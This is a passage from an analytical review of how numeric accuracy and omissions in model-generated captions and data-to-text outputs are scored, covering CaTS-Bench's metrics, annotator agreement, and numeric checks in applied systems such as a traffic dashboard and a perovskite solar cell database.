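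The other values are also low, though less so than they seem. If people judged each caption only as factual or not, and 18% were factual, a measure that gave every caption a different score could reach at most √(2 × 0.18 × 0.82), or 0.54, with the usual correction for ties, even if it ranked all the factual captions first. ChartVE, a small model that Huang and colleagues trained to judge whether a chart supports a sentence, does about as well as the much larger GPT-4V.

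GPT-4V was also poor at evaluating its own output. When Huang and colleagues used it to both correct captions and score the results, it rated its own corrections highly, but human annotation and other measures showed more errors in them than in a rival method's corrections.

### Ratings of whole texts

Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared 29 automatic measures with human ratings of two sets of 100 texts. The texts were written from triples, which are facts made up of a subject, a property and a value ("Sales, maximum, 150"). Three people rated each text on a three-point scale for how well it represented its triples.

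On the older set, the average verdict of three language models had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.635. On the new set, the highest was 0.733, for BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings. Even there, BLEURT's scores account for only about 54% of the variance in the ratings. BLEU's correlations were between 0.13 and 0.40, depending on the set and the format of the triples.

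The language models were sensitive to formatting that no human rater would care about. Replacing special characters in the triples with spaces and tidying the spacing lowered their combined correlation on the older set from 0.635 to 0.367, but made almost no difference on the new set. Huidrom and colleagues suspect that the older set was in the models' training data and that the new format made it harder to recognise which text belonged to which triples. If so, the 0.635 correlation was partly due to memorisation.

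These results are little help in judging the balance between wrong and missing numbers. The texts describe things like people and cities rather than series of values. Each text also gets a single rating, so a text that states a fact wrongly can get the same rating as one that leaves it out.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can also mark individual errors, as the basketball annotators did. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared models with trained crowdworkers on 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The models agreed only moderately with people, but they made mistakes at a similar rate to the crowdworkers and cost far less.

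Kasner and colleagues measure agreement between two annotators with an F-score based on the number of characters both marked. Suppose one annotator marks "155" in the sales caption and another marks "ended at 155". They agree completely about the error, but the shared text is 3 of the first annotator's 3 characters and 3 of the second's 12. The F-score is the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.25, which is 0.40. A low score can therefore come from differences in the length of the marks as well as from real disagreement. Kasner and colleagues also report a measure that gives credit for near misses.

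In a preliminary test on 84 texts, Llama 3.3 scored 0.20 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.25 against the researchers' own annotations. Asking Llama to reason first reduced the number of errors it marked from 2.4 to 0.8 per text and lowered its score to 0.09. Its reasoning tended to produce arguments for leaving errors unmarked.

Human annotators don't necessarily agree with each other much better than automatic scores agree with them. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marking errors in generated summaries agreed with F-scores of 0.11 to 0.20 when the error category had to match and 0.28 to 0.34 when it didn't. The model Gemma 3 agreed with them even less, with F-scores of 0.04 to 0.10 and 0.16 to 0.23 respectively. Because the two people disagreed so much, even an excellent program couldn't have agreed closely with both.

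### Judging explanations of time series

Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *TSQueryBench*, tested whether language models can judge statements about time series when they have the raw values. They generated 500 artificial series, each with a question such as "Is there an anomaly?" and three answers. One answer is correct, one has the right pattern but altered numbers, and one is wrong. Six models wrote answers of their own, chose the best of the three and labelled each of the three separately:

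| Model | Wrote a correct answer | Chose the correct answer | Labelled an answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Random guessing | about 0% | 33% | 33% |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge such explanations more reliably than they write them. The raw percentages support this, but they favour judging, which, unlike writing, a model can get right by guessing. Llama 3.1 labelled answers slightly worse than chance, and Claude 3 Haiku barely better than chance. On four of the ten question types, Haiku's accuracy was exactly what it would have got by giving every answer the same label. Qwen's results are much more convincing, and the best models of late 2026 would probably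 do better still.

The test also differs from human annotation in what it counts as an error. No person labelled the three answers. A program altered each true value by a random amount of up to 15%, so a third of the altered numbers are still within the usual 5% tolerance. In one example, the answer gives a jump of 451.5% as 470.4%, an error of 4.2%, although its other altered number is 14% off. A judge that applied the 5% tolerance could therefore lose marks. The program also made the wrong answers wordier and more hesitant than the correct ones, so a judge could reject some of them on style alone.

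None of the three answers tests omission by leaving out a number that the correct answer contains. But omission counted when the models wrote their own answers. One question asked for a comparison of variability before and after a change, and a model described the swings without giving standard deviations. Its answer was faulted for the missing values as well as for misplacing the change. The missing values could be counted as an error because the question specified what the answer should contain.

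### Whether annotators record omissions

Most of these annotators had no way to record an omission because the basketball protocol has no category for it. Thomson and colleagues argue that omissions are inevitable, since a 300-word report can't convey 1,000 data points, and that choosing the most useful points is a matter of content selection rather than accuracy. The closest category is context error, which could cover "Sales rose from 120 to a peak of 150" when sales have since fallen. But 50 of the 51 context errors in the competition's training texts involved players' names, typically implying that someone played for the wrong team.

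Huang and colleagues don't have an omission category either, but they point out that a program for correcting captions could remove every error by deleting all the words. They therefore also measure how much of the caption the program changes.

In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems* (Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi, 2024), 15 annotators checked 450 texts from 15 systems. Each text was supposed to mention every part of every input triple, and the annotators marked omissions in the input instead of the text. They marked 289 omissions and 306 additions, meaning content with no basis in the input. GPT-3.5 had 13 omissions and 26 additions, and Llama 2 had 24 and 32.

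The counts depend heavily on the instructions. If a text leaves out a whole triple, the annotator marks its subject, property and value as three omissions. The instructions are less clear about wrong numbers. Under the definitions, a wrong number is neither an omission nor an addition, because the text expresses the value, but incorrectly. But in one of the examples given to annotators, writing "youth team" for "youth club" counts as both. By the same logic, writing 155 for 142 would also be both an omission and an addition.

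Systems with more omissions also had more additions, with a correlation of 0.715. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi suggest that the two errors may have a common cause. Double marking may also partly explain the correlation, since every substitution that annotators mark as both an omission and an addition raises it.

Human ratings provide some evidence that the omission counts are meaningful. The study also lists the data coverage scores that human raters gave 13 of the systems in a 2020 competition. The correlation between these scores and the number of omissions marked is −0.91, so systems with more omissions tended to score lower on coverage. Without the two systems that omitted the most, the correlation weakens to −0.57, which is still in the expected direction but much less certain with only 11 systems.

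How closely people agree on individual omissions is unknown, because each annotator had a different set of 30 texts and none of the other studies here reports agreement on omissions. Annotators would probably agree closely when applying a rule as mechanical as "every part of every triple", but that rule works only because the inputs had at most seven triples. People deciding which of 1,000 values a caption should mention would have to judge importance, and they could easily disagree.

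One way to handle this is to have several people write captions for the same data and weight each value by how many of them include it. If four of five writers give the final month's sales of 142 and only one mentions the dip to 128, omitting the 142 would carry four times the penalty of omitting the 128.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies checks a recall-weighted numeric score, such as CaTS-Bench's, against readers' judgements. They test whether programs find errors or predict general ratings, which does not show how many wrong numbers a reader would accept in exchange for more correct ones. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how to evaluate explanations of time series and that studies often rely on improvised measures or small human evaluations.

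A direct test of how heavily readers penalise false numbers could use pairs like caption A, with 4 correct numbers, and caption B, with 8 correct and 6 false. The two captions score equally if each false number cancels two thirds of a correct one. If readers who know which numbers are false prefer A, their penalty is heavier than two thirds, and pairs with other mixtures would narrow it down. A weight of 0.3 on precision implies a much lighter penalty.

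Ratings from readers without the data would be unreliable, because these readers can't tell which numbers in B are false and may like the extra detail. A better test would have them use the captions to make decisions, such as how much stock to order, and then measure how much their mistakes cost.

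## Benchmark results: how the ranking of models changes with the score

CaTS-Bench scores every set of captions in two ways, so its results show how much a ranking depends on the score. The models it covers date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are better evidence about the scores than about what models can do now.

### What the models had to write

Zhou and colleagues cut windows of random length out of longer series, such as five years of a country's death rate or two years of monthly crossings at a border post. The training windows come from the first 80% of each series and the test windows from the rest. A test window has 26.8 values on average, but the average ranges across domains from 3.6 for road injuries to 76.9 for crime.

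The model receives the values, a line plot and some context, including the unit, the place and the all-time mean, standard deviation and extremes. It has to compute the same statistics for the window. The instructions call for one paragraph of four to five sentences and explicitly list the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation as numbers to include, though they also state that not every item may be needed. A caption without a mean has therefore usually left out something the user wanted. That was less clear in the 2025 thesis, where Zhou and colleagues wrote that they did not explicitly tell models to compute statistics.

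Each final score is an equally weighted average over ten domains, so the 100 captions about CO₂ emissions count as much as the 323 about border crossings.

### Two rankings of the same captions

These are the results for 8 of the 20 models in the main comparison, scored against the human-rewritten captions. The last three columns give statistical inference accuracy.

| Captions by | Numeric fidelity | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
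|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.757 | 89.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.745 | 81.6% | 98.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.739 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.669 | 84.2% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.665 | 55.4% | 89.0% | 78.1% |
| QwenVL, writing code | 0.637 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| QwenVL | 0.544 | 49.6% | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| SmolVLM | 0.508 | 47.6% | 86.0% | 64.7% |

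The code-writing QwenVL writes a Python program whose output is the caption, so the program calculates the mean. This model ranks first of the 20 on the mean but fourteenth on numeric fidelity, just behind Llama 3.2 Vision, which gets nearly half of its stated means wrong.

A fidelity score of 0.637 corresponds to a recall of about 48% under the weighted sum, or 55% under the harmonic form. For Llama the figures are 52% and 58%. Llama therefore recovers 3 or 4 more reference numbers in every hundred, and some of those may match by chance. A program can calculate any statistic exactly, but it cannot determine which figures the editors chose to include. For most purposes the code-writing model looks like the better choice, although Llama ranks higher on fidelity.

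Zhou and colleagues credit the gain over plain QwenVL to running code. That is probably mostly right, but the code-writing version has 32 billion parameters and the plain one has 7 billion, so some of the gain may come from its size.

Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between fidelity and accuracy on the mean is 0.75, so models that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other. Half of the disagreement comes from the only model that writes code, and without it the correlation rises to 0.87.

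The agreement can also disappear in a smaller group. Five proprietary models in the thesis had these scores:

| Captions by | Numeric score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.714 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.677 | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.644 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.623 | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.613 | 70.7% |

The rank correlation here is −0.9, so the ranking is almost completely reversed. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview is odd, because the same model answered every question correctly when asked which of two series had the higher mean. Comparing two means is easier than calculating one, but a model that never fails at the comparison should not fail half the time at the calculation. It may have stated only a few means, so that a handful of errors produced a high error rate. The thesis does not report the attempt rates needed to check this.

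The newest general-purpose models with published CaTS-Bench results also change places depending on the score. GPT-5.1 scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash on fidelity, 0.820 to 0.783, a gap equal to about five points of recall. But only 92.6% of the means it states are right, compared with 96.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, so it gets the mean wrong more than twice as often. Both models get at least 99% of their stated maxima and minima right, so those two statistics no longer separate them.

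ChatTS, a model built for time series, gets 92.9% of its stated means right, slightly more than GPT-5.1, but only 70.1% of its stated maxima, and its fidelity score is 0.587. It would be strange for a model to calculate averages well yet fail to find the largest value in a list. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, the number of means it stated would help explain the result, but Zhou and colleagues don't report it.

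A change to a model's input can improve one score and lower another. On a subset of the data, giving Idefics 2 the line plot as well as the values lowered its fidelity score from 0.446 to 0.279, but raised its accuracy on the mean from 42% to 55% and on the maximum from 81% to 88%. For plain QwenVL, adding the plot raised fidelity by 0.056 and barely changed accuracy on the mean.

### How often the models stated a value

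Zhou and colleagues publish an attempt rate, a count of omissions and a "success rate" for each statistic, for four models and eight of the ten domains. They define success as the share of *attempts* that are correct, but the figures don't fit that definition.

For the minimum in the demography captions, QwenVL's success rate and attempt rate are both 0.5083, with 59 omissions in 120 captions. It therefore stated the minimum in 61 captions, and 61/120 is 0.5083. If the success rate is a share of all captions, all 61 stated minima are right. If it were a share of attempts, about half of the 61 would be wrong, and the nearest possible rate would be 31/61, or 0.5082, rather than 0.5083.

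The success rate does not exceed the attempt rate in any of the 128 cells, and in many cells the two are identical to four decimals. This is expected if both rates have the same denominator.

The main results, by contrast, do seem to use attempts as the denominator. QwenVL's success rates for the minimum add up to 3.60 over the eight domains. Its published average of 0.601 over ten domains requires a total of 6.01, so the two remaining domains would have to contribute 2.41, which is more than two perfect scores. Dividing by attempts removes the contradiction. (For the code-writing model, a gap of at least 1.6 points remains on the maximum, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.)

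The recalculated figures give a different picture of where QwenVL is reliable:

| Domain | Captions | Minimum stated | Correct | Published "success" | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales | 109 | 108 | 72 | 66% | 67% |
| Road injuries | 152 | 119 | 97 | 64% | 82% |
| Diet | 211 | 187 | 111 | 53% | 59% |
| Demography | 120 | 61 | 61 | 51% | 100% |
| Border crossings | 323 | 307 | 124 | 38% | 40% |
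| COVID-19 | 300 | 244 | 106 | 35% | 43% |
| Agriculture | 167 | 142 | 59 | 35% | 42% |
| Crime | 153 | 150 | 27 | 18% | 18% |

Demography moves from fourth place to first. Someone who took the published definition literally would distrust half the minimums in these captions, although none is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also suggest multiplying the success rate by the attempt rate to get the share of all captions with a correct value. Here that would give 26%, half the true figure.

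Every minimum that plain QwenVL gave for demography was correct, but it isn't the best model there because it left out nearly half of them. The code-writing version gave 113 minima and got 112 right, or 99.1%. It ranks below plain QwenVL by accuracy when attempted, even though it gave 51 more correct values and only one wrong one. GPT-4o gave 119 minima, all correct, and only ties with plain QwenVL on this score.

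Adding up the eight domains gives the following counts for the mean:

| Captions by | Correct mean | Wrong mean | No mean | Correct minus wrong, per 100 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVL, writing code | 1,437 | 48 | 50 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 1,326 | 204 | 5 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,280 | 238 | 17 | 68 |
| QwenVL | 545 | 845 | 145 | −20 |

The last column ranks a wrong number below a missing one, as some question-answering leaderboards do. One of these is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. It adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero when the model declines, on a scale from −100 to 100. At its release only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Three of the four captioning models score far higher than that because their input contains the data,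 and they only need to do the arithmetic. QwenVL scored −20, so it would have done better by leaving out every mean. CaTS-Bench's own two measures can't show this because neither goes below zero.

Based on the recalculated figures, the length of a series seems to affect accuracy on the mean, although Zhou and colleagues conclude from the same tables that it doesn't. GPT-4o gets at least 98% of its means right in each of the five domains with fewer than 12 values per series on average. In the three domains with longer series, it gets 93% for crime, 84% for border crossings and 54% for COVID-19. These three are also the worst domains for Gemini 2.0 Flash and for plain QwenVL, which gets 13% for COVID-19.

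Crime series are slightly longer than COVID-19 series and yet much easier, so length can't be the whole explanation. Even the code-writing model gets only 85% of its COVID-19 means right. Many of these series may contain very small daily counts, where ordinary rounding exceeds a 5% tolerance. If a caption rounds a mean of 0.14 deaths a day to 0.1, it is off by 29%.

### The trouble with standard deviations

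Zhou and colleagues report that standard deviations reveal a "fundamental capability gap" in every model they examined this way. Two features of the results suggest that the benchmark accounts for part of the gap. Both explanations below are inferences from the published tables.

In agriculture, diet and Walmart sales, all four models have a success rate of zero. The count of nulls, which elsewhere means omissions, equals the number of captions in each domain (167, 211 and 109). But the attempt rates for the same captions are between 72% and 100%. Taken literally, these figures mean that GPT-4o both stated a standard deviation in all 167 agriculture captions and omitted it from all 167.

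The benchmark probably stores no true standard deviation for these three domains, so the checking program had nothing to compare the stated values with and recorded a null every time. The code-writing model is unlikely to have failed on all 109 Walmart series when it succeeded on 147 of 150 crime series.

The results for the newer models don't seem to include these zeros. Three zeros among ten domains would limit any average to 0.70, but Gemini 3 Flash averages 0.718 for the standard deviation.

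In the other five domains the models did get some standard deviations right. These are their accuracies when attempted:

| Domain | Average length | QwenVL, writing code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road injuries | 3.6 | 2% | 27% | 13% |
| Demography | 5.0 | 4% | 52% | 29% |
| Border crossings | 21.5 | 79% | 44% | 46% |
| COVID-19 | 71.8 | 84% | 37% | 34% |
| Crime | 76.9 | 98% | 48% | 48% |

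The program fails on nearly all the short series and does worse on them than models that estimate the value without code, even though short series should be the easiest for a program. This would make sense if the program and the benchmark used different formulas.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and there are two conventions for the average. One divides the sum of squares by n, the number of values. The other divides by n − 1, which corrects for the fact that a small sample tends to understate the spread of the population it comes from. The second result is larger by a factor of

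√(n / (n − 1)).

The difference is only 0.7% for 77 values, but it is 5.4% for 10 values, 11.8% for 5 and 22.5% for 3. The two conventions therefore differ by more than a 5% tolerance on every series of 10 values or fewer, unless all the values are equal.

One reference caption shows that the benchmark calculates standard deviation by dividing by the number of values, not by one less. The caption describes severe motorcycle injuries in San Luis Obispo County, which started at 32 and fell to 23, with a mean of 27.67 and a standard deviation of 3.68. A mean of 27.67 requires three values that add up to 83, so the middle one is 28. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 40.67. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives 3.68, as in the caption, while dividing by 2 gives 4.51.

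The instructions for the code-writing model suggest Python's `statistics` library. Its function `stdev` divides by n − 1, and `pstdev` divides by n. A model that uses `stdev`, as most programmers would, gets a defensible answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

The domains with longer series allow a rough check of this explanation. If window lengths are spread evenly from 5 up to the maximum that gives the observed average, 18% of border-crossing series and 4% of crime series would have 10 values or fewer. The program fails on 21% and 2% respectively, about what the explanation predicts. The failures on COVID-19 must have another cause, but the program is almost as bad at means there, so those failures are weak evidence about standard deviations in particular.

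Some of the capability gap remains in the three domains with longer series, where the formula hardly matters. GPT-4o gets 42% of its standard deviations right there, the code-writing model 85%, and plain QwenVL less than 5% in each domain. So models that don't run code are poor at this calculation. But Zhou and colleagues' further conclusion, that code rarely helps, depends on the domains where the scoring probably went wrong.

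The same problem may affect the comparison of GPT-5.1, which scored 52.3% on the standard deviation, with Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 71.8%. If one tends to divide by n − 1 and the other by n, part of that difference comes from using different formulas. Evaluators could avoid this by naming the formula in the instructions or accepting both results.

### Fine-tuning and the Malawi captions

To illustrate how fine-tuning can teach a model to guess, Zhou and colleagues compare two captions that LLaVA v1.6, an open model, wrote about farm productivity in Malawi from 2008 to 2017. Before fine-tuning, it gave no mean, which they describe as a form of "self-awareness". After fine-tuning, it gave a mean that they count as a failure, although the value is within their 5% tolerance.

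The false historical mean in the same sentence is the serious mistake. A reader would conclude that productivity was 5% above its long-term level, when it was 60% above. The statistical check skips this number. (The current instructions supply the all-time mean, so a model that made this mistake today would have failed to copy a figure. The Malawi captions date from the thesis and may come from different instructions.)

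The supposedly cautious caption is no better. It puts the index's peak of 110.47 in 2014 and gives 100.06 for 2017. The index actually peaked in 2017, so the caption's closing figure is 9.4% too low and makes a record year look weak. The caption also puts the index below 100 in 2015, the base year, when the index is 100 by definition.

Under the nearest-number rule, the two captions get the same recall:

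| Reference value | Nearest number before fine-tuning | Nearest number after |
|---|---|---|
| 85.99 (first year) | 85.99 | 85.99 |
| 110.47 (peak) | 110.47 | 110.47 |
| 100.0 (index in 2015) | 100 | 100 |
| 107.82 (2013) | 110.47 | 110.47 |
| 98.93 (mean) | 100 | 99.88 |
| 61.88 (historical mean) | 85.99, no match | 85.99, no match |

Both captions recall five of six values and score 0.88 with the weighted sum. The first gets credit for a mean it never mentions, because 100 happens to be within 5% of it. The false closing value doesn't lower the first caption's score, and the false historical mean lowers the second caption's score no more than leaving it out would have.

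The thesis's second example of a failure is a caption about road injuries in Santa Barbara County that gives a standard deviation of 19.79. The reference caption beside it is about San Luis Obispo County, so comparing the two doesn't show whether 19.79 is wrong.

The overall results are more informative than either example:

| Model | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
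| Idefics 2 | 0.514 | 0.748 | 46.0% | 85.9% |
| QwenVL | 0.544 | 0.669 | 49.6% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.665 | 0.740 | 55.4% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | 0.652 | 0.703 | 61.7% | 65.1% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 0.597 | 0.589 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| SmolVLM | 0.508 | 0.604 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Fine-tuning improved four of the six models on both measures, so it doesn't generally trade accuracy for coverage. The exception is SmolVLM, the smallest model, whose captions match more of the reference numbers after fine-tuning but are less accurate on each of the means, maxima and minima they state. Measuring fidelity alone would miss this loss of accuracy.

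Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check the content of about 1,300 captions from Idefics 2. The share that mentioned an average or similar value rose from 14.0% before fine-tuning to 95.5% after. Combined with the accuracy figures, this gives a rough estimate of 6 correct means and 8 wrong ones per 100 captions before fine-tuning. Afterwards, there were about 82 correct and 13 wrong. The model produced more false means, as the argument about training predicts, but it gained roughly 13 correct ones for each additional false one.

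There is no such count for SmolVLM. If its attempt rate rose as much as Idefics 2's, it now writes about 54 false means per 100 captions, up from 7. Zhou and colleagues warn about this outcome, which would result from a weak model learning a habit that suits a stronger one.

### Separate figures for precision, recall and coverage

Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Perception from Description*, do not use a single combined score. They compare their model, CGTime, with ten others on 2,000 captions, half for single series and half for several series recorded together. Each request lists 16 properties to consider, such as the median, the number of peaks or how closely the series move together, without giving their values.

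A fixed set of search rules extracts the numeric claims and links each one to a property, so this is labelled matching. The score for a claim then falls gradually as the error grows. For a median or a maximum, an exact value scores 1, an error of 5% scores 0.88, an error of 10% scores 0.61 and an error of 20% scores 0.14. Feng and colleagues use these scores in two ways:

- **Precision** is the average score of the claims in a caption, averaged over the captions that contain at least one recognised claim.
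- **Recall** is the sum of the scores divided by the number of requested properties that have a defined value, averaged over all 2,000 captions.

They also define *coverage* as the share of captions with at least one recognised claim. It works like an attempt rate for whole captions.

The last two columns of the next table combine the published precision and recall into weighted F-scores, which Feng and colleagues don't report:

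| Captions by | Precision | Recall | F-score, 0.3 on precision | F-score, 0.7 on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGTime | 0.399 | 0.186 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Time-MQA-Qwen | 0.348 | 0.024 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.306 | 0.063 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.270 | 0.097 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.247 | 0.110 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

CGTime ranks first on every score. Among the other ten models, the rank correlation between precision and recall is −0.04, so a model's rank on one barely helps predict its rank on the other. GPT-OSS 20B has the highest recall of the ten but the third-lowest precision. It ranks first among them when precision has a weight of 0.3 in the combined score, and fifth when the weight is 0.7.

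The results for Time-MQA-Qwen, a model trained to answer questions about time series, show why coverage matters. It has the second-highest precision of all the models, but only 525 of its 2,000 captions contain a recognised claim. The model reached the output length limit in 1,571 responses, which suggests that it often failed to produce a normal caption, rather than withholding doubtful numbers. Precision does not distinguish between these two behaviours.

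CGTime's lead also needs qualification because Feng and colleagues trained it with the same extraction rules that score the captions, so it could have learned phrasings that the rules match. Its reward also included a bonus for mentioning more properties. They acknowledge that familiarity with the task may have helped. The scoring also excludes claims about properties outside the 16, so a caption could include an invented figure such as the 12% rise in sales without losing precision.

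CGTime's precision, 0.399 overall, also varies widely between kinds of numbers. Every request for a single series calls for plain values such as the minimum and maximum, but only 111 of CGTime's 1,000 captions for these series contain a recognised claim of this kind. The average score for plain values in those 111 captions is 0.077. For derived properties of a single series, such as the number of peaks or the strength of a seasonal pattern, the average is 0.490.

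When Feng and colleagues asked for one value at a time, so that the models could not omit it, CGTime scored 0.137 on the plain values and GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.590. On the derived properties, CGTime scored 0.359 and GPT-5.4 nano 0.154. GPT-5.4 nano is therefore the better choice for a user who wants to know the highest monthly sales figure, even though it has lower precision and recall than CGTime in the captioning test.

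## Numeric checks in applied systems

A benchmark only has to score a false number, but the operator of a working system also has to decide what to do with it. The operator can reject the whole text, delete the number, or publish the text unchanged and hope a reader notices the error. The right choice depends on how much harm wrong and missing numbers each do in that field.

Two of the systems below are in regular use: a database that a language model fills with data from new papers on solar cells, and commercial software that writes up medical consultations. A New York traffic project has a public dashboard with model-written monthly summaries. The financial question-answering system and the Spanish weather generator are research prototypes.

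### One score from three measures

Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems*, had Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, report on traffic before and after New York began charging drivers to enter part of Manhattan in January 2025. A vision model counted road users in snapshots from 936 public cameras, and a program calculated the totals, averages and changes. Gemini therefore only had to pick out and copy the right figures. Three measures make up the score:

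- **Numeric Consistency Score.** For each required number with true value g and reported value y, the error is |y − g| / max(1, |g|), up to a limit of 1. The score is 1 minus the average error.
- **Content Match F1.** This is an F-score with equal weights that compares the report's findings with an expert's checklist. Numbers have to be close, for example within 1 percentage point for a percentage change.
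- **Hallucination Rate.** This is the share of numeric and spatial claims that have no support in the statistics or fall outside the tolerance.

The final score is 0.40 × consistency + 0.40 × F1 + 0.20 × (1 − hallucination rate). These are the results for four prompts, each more detailed than the last:

| Prompt | Consistency | F1 | Hallucination rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short general instruction | 0.148 | 0.000 | 85.7% | 0.088 |
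| Required headings and topics | 0.336 | 0.222 | 80.0% | 0.263 |
| Required numbers added | 0.085 | 0.204 | 100% | 0.116 |
| Expert examples added | 0.496 | 0.227 | 66.7% | 0.356 |

The third prompt required both years' values, the absolute change and the percentage change for every major claim. Gemini misread the statistics and made up figures to meet this requirement. When given short expert reports to imitate, it copied more of the numbers correctly, but two thirds of the claims in its best report were still unsupported. The rates may be based on very few claims, since they equal 6/7, 4/5 and 2/3. Zuo and colleagues also kept only the best of three runs for each prompt.

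They give no reason for the weights, which affect the order at the bottom of the table. The third prompt ranks above the first even though its numbers were less accurate and none of its claims had support. With equal weights on the three measures, the two would nearly tie at 0.10. A blank report would beat both with 0.20, if making no claims counts as a hallucination rate of zero.

The definition of consistency doesn't specify how to score a required number that is missing. If it counts as an error of 1, which would fit the first report's low score, guessing the number can never lower consistency, because no error exceeds 1. The denominator also makes the measure lenient for small values. Traffic density is the average number of road users per snapshot, so if Gemini reports a truck density of 0.4 as 0.2, the error is 0.2 rather than 0.5.

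The project also has a stricter check, separate from the formula. A program compares the numbers in each report with the statistics before accepting it. If any number is out of tolerance, the program rejects the report and prompts Gemini again with a hint, such as an instruction to recompute the change in truck traffic. With a retry, the reader may get the right figure instead of a missing one. The published hallucination rates are so high that they presumably come from reports that had not passed this check.

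### Looking for the number in the source

In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) built READ, a system in which a language model searches a long document and answers questions about it. They tested it with 51 questions on the 780-page accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so confusing the two changes an amount by a factor of 100. The header that gives the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure.

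The program converts the units and accepts an answer within 0.5% of the true value. The stated reason is that this tolerance treats 48,964.89 and 48,964.9 as equal but separates 48,964 from 18,942. The first pair differs by 0.00002% and the second by 61%, so almost any tolerance would give the same results. The limit is ten times stricter than the usual 5%, but when the true value is 48,964.89 crore rupees, an answer can still pass with an error of about 245 crore (2.45 billion) rupees.

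Tamang and colleagues use a separate test, called groundedness, to check whether every figure in an answer appears in the retrieved text. It doesn't need the true answer, so it could run while the system is in use. It catches invented figures but not a real figure from the wrong row or year. Taken literally, it also flags correctly calculated figures. One question asks for the difference between the fiscal deficit and the revenue surplus, which is 30,021.95 crore. That number appears nowhere in the accounts, because the researchers made sure that the answers to their calculation questions were not already in print.

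The solar cell database PERLA uses a similar test to decide what to store. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes how PERLA uses the model Claude Sonnet 4 to extract the properties of solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystalline materials. A program then searches the original paper for each extracted value. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts "21.3", "21.30", "21%" or "0.213". For a voltage of 0.548 volts, it also accepts 548 millivolts. If it finds none of the accepted forms, it deletes the value, which turns a suspected error into an omission.

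This is value-only matching, so the 21.3 could belong to another cell in the same paper. Accepting "21%" as a match also lets an invented decimal through. The search can also miss a correct value that the paper writes in words or that the conversion from PDF has damaged. In the Gujarat accounts, for example, the conversion turned an interest rate of 11.00% into 1100 and put the decimal point in the table cell below. An exact search of the converted text would accept the wrong rate and reject the right one.

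### What deletion loses

PERLA has a second filter, based on physics. A solar cell's efficiency follows from its current density, its voltage and its fill factor, which is the cell's maximum power as a percentage of current times voltage:

efficiency (%) = current density (mA/cm²) × voltage (V) × fill factor (%) / 100.

The program discards an entry if the model has extracted all four values and the stated efficiency differs from the calculated one by more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 4,279 entries the model extracted, 99.6% satisfy this rule, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 entries that people had collected earlier.

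The comparison is weak evidence of who reads papers more accurately. According to FAIRmat's *Physics Consistency Filter*, part of the database's documentation, PERLA admits only entries that pass the rule, while the older entries never had to pass it. Many of the older entries may also be averages over several cells, and the formula need not hold for averages. An entry can also pass but be wrong if all four values come from the wrong cell.

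The filter can also discard correct entries. Suppose a cell has a current density of 24.04, a voltage of 1.1045 and a fill factor of 80.45%, which gives an efficiency of 21.36%. A paper might round these to 24.0, 1.10, 80% and 21.4%. The formula then gives 21.12%, which is 0.28 points below the stated efficiency, so the filter discards the entry even though every published figure was rounded correctly.

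Shabih and colleagues don't report how many values the two filters remove. They do report how Claude Sonnet 4 performed before filtering, on 20 papers describing 101 cells:

| Value | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Voltage | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Current density | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Bandgap | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Layer thickness | 0.90 | 0.13 |

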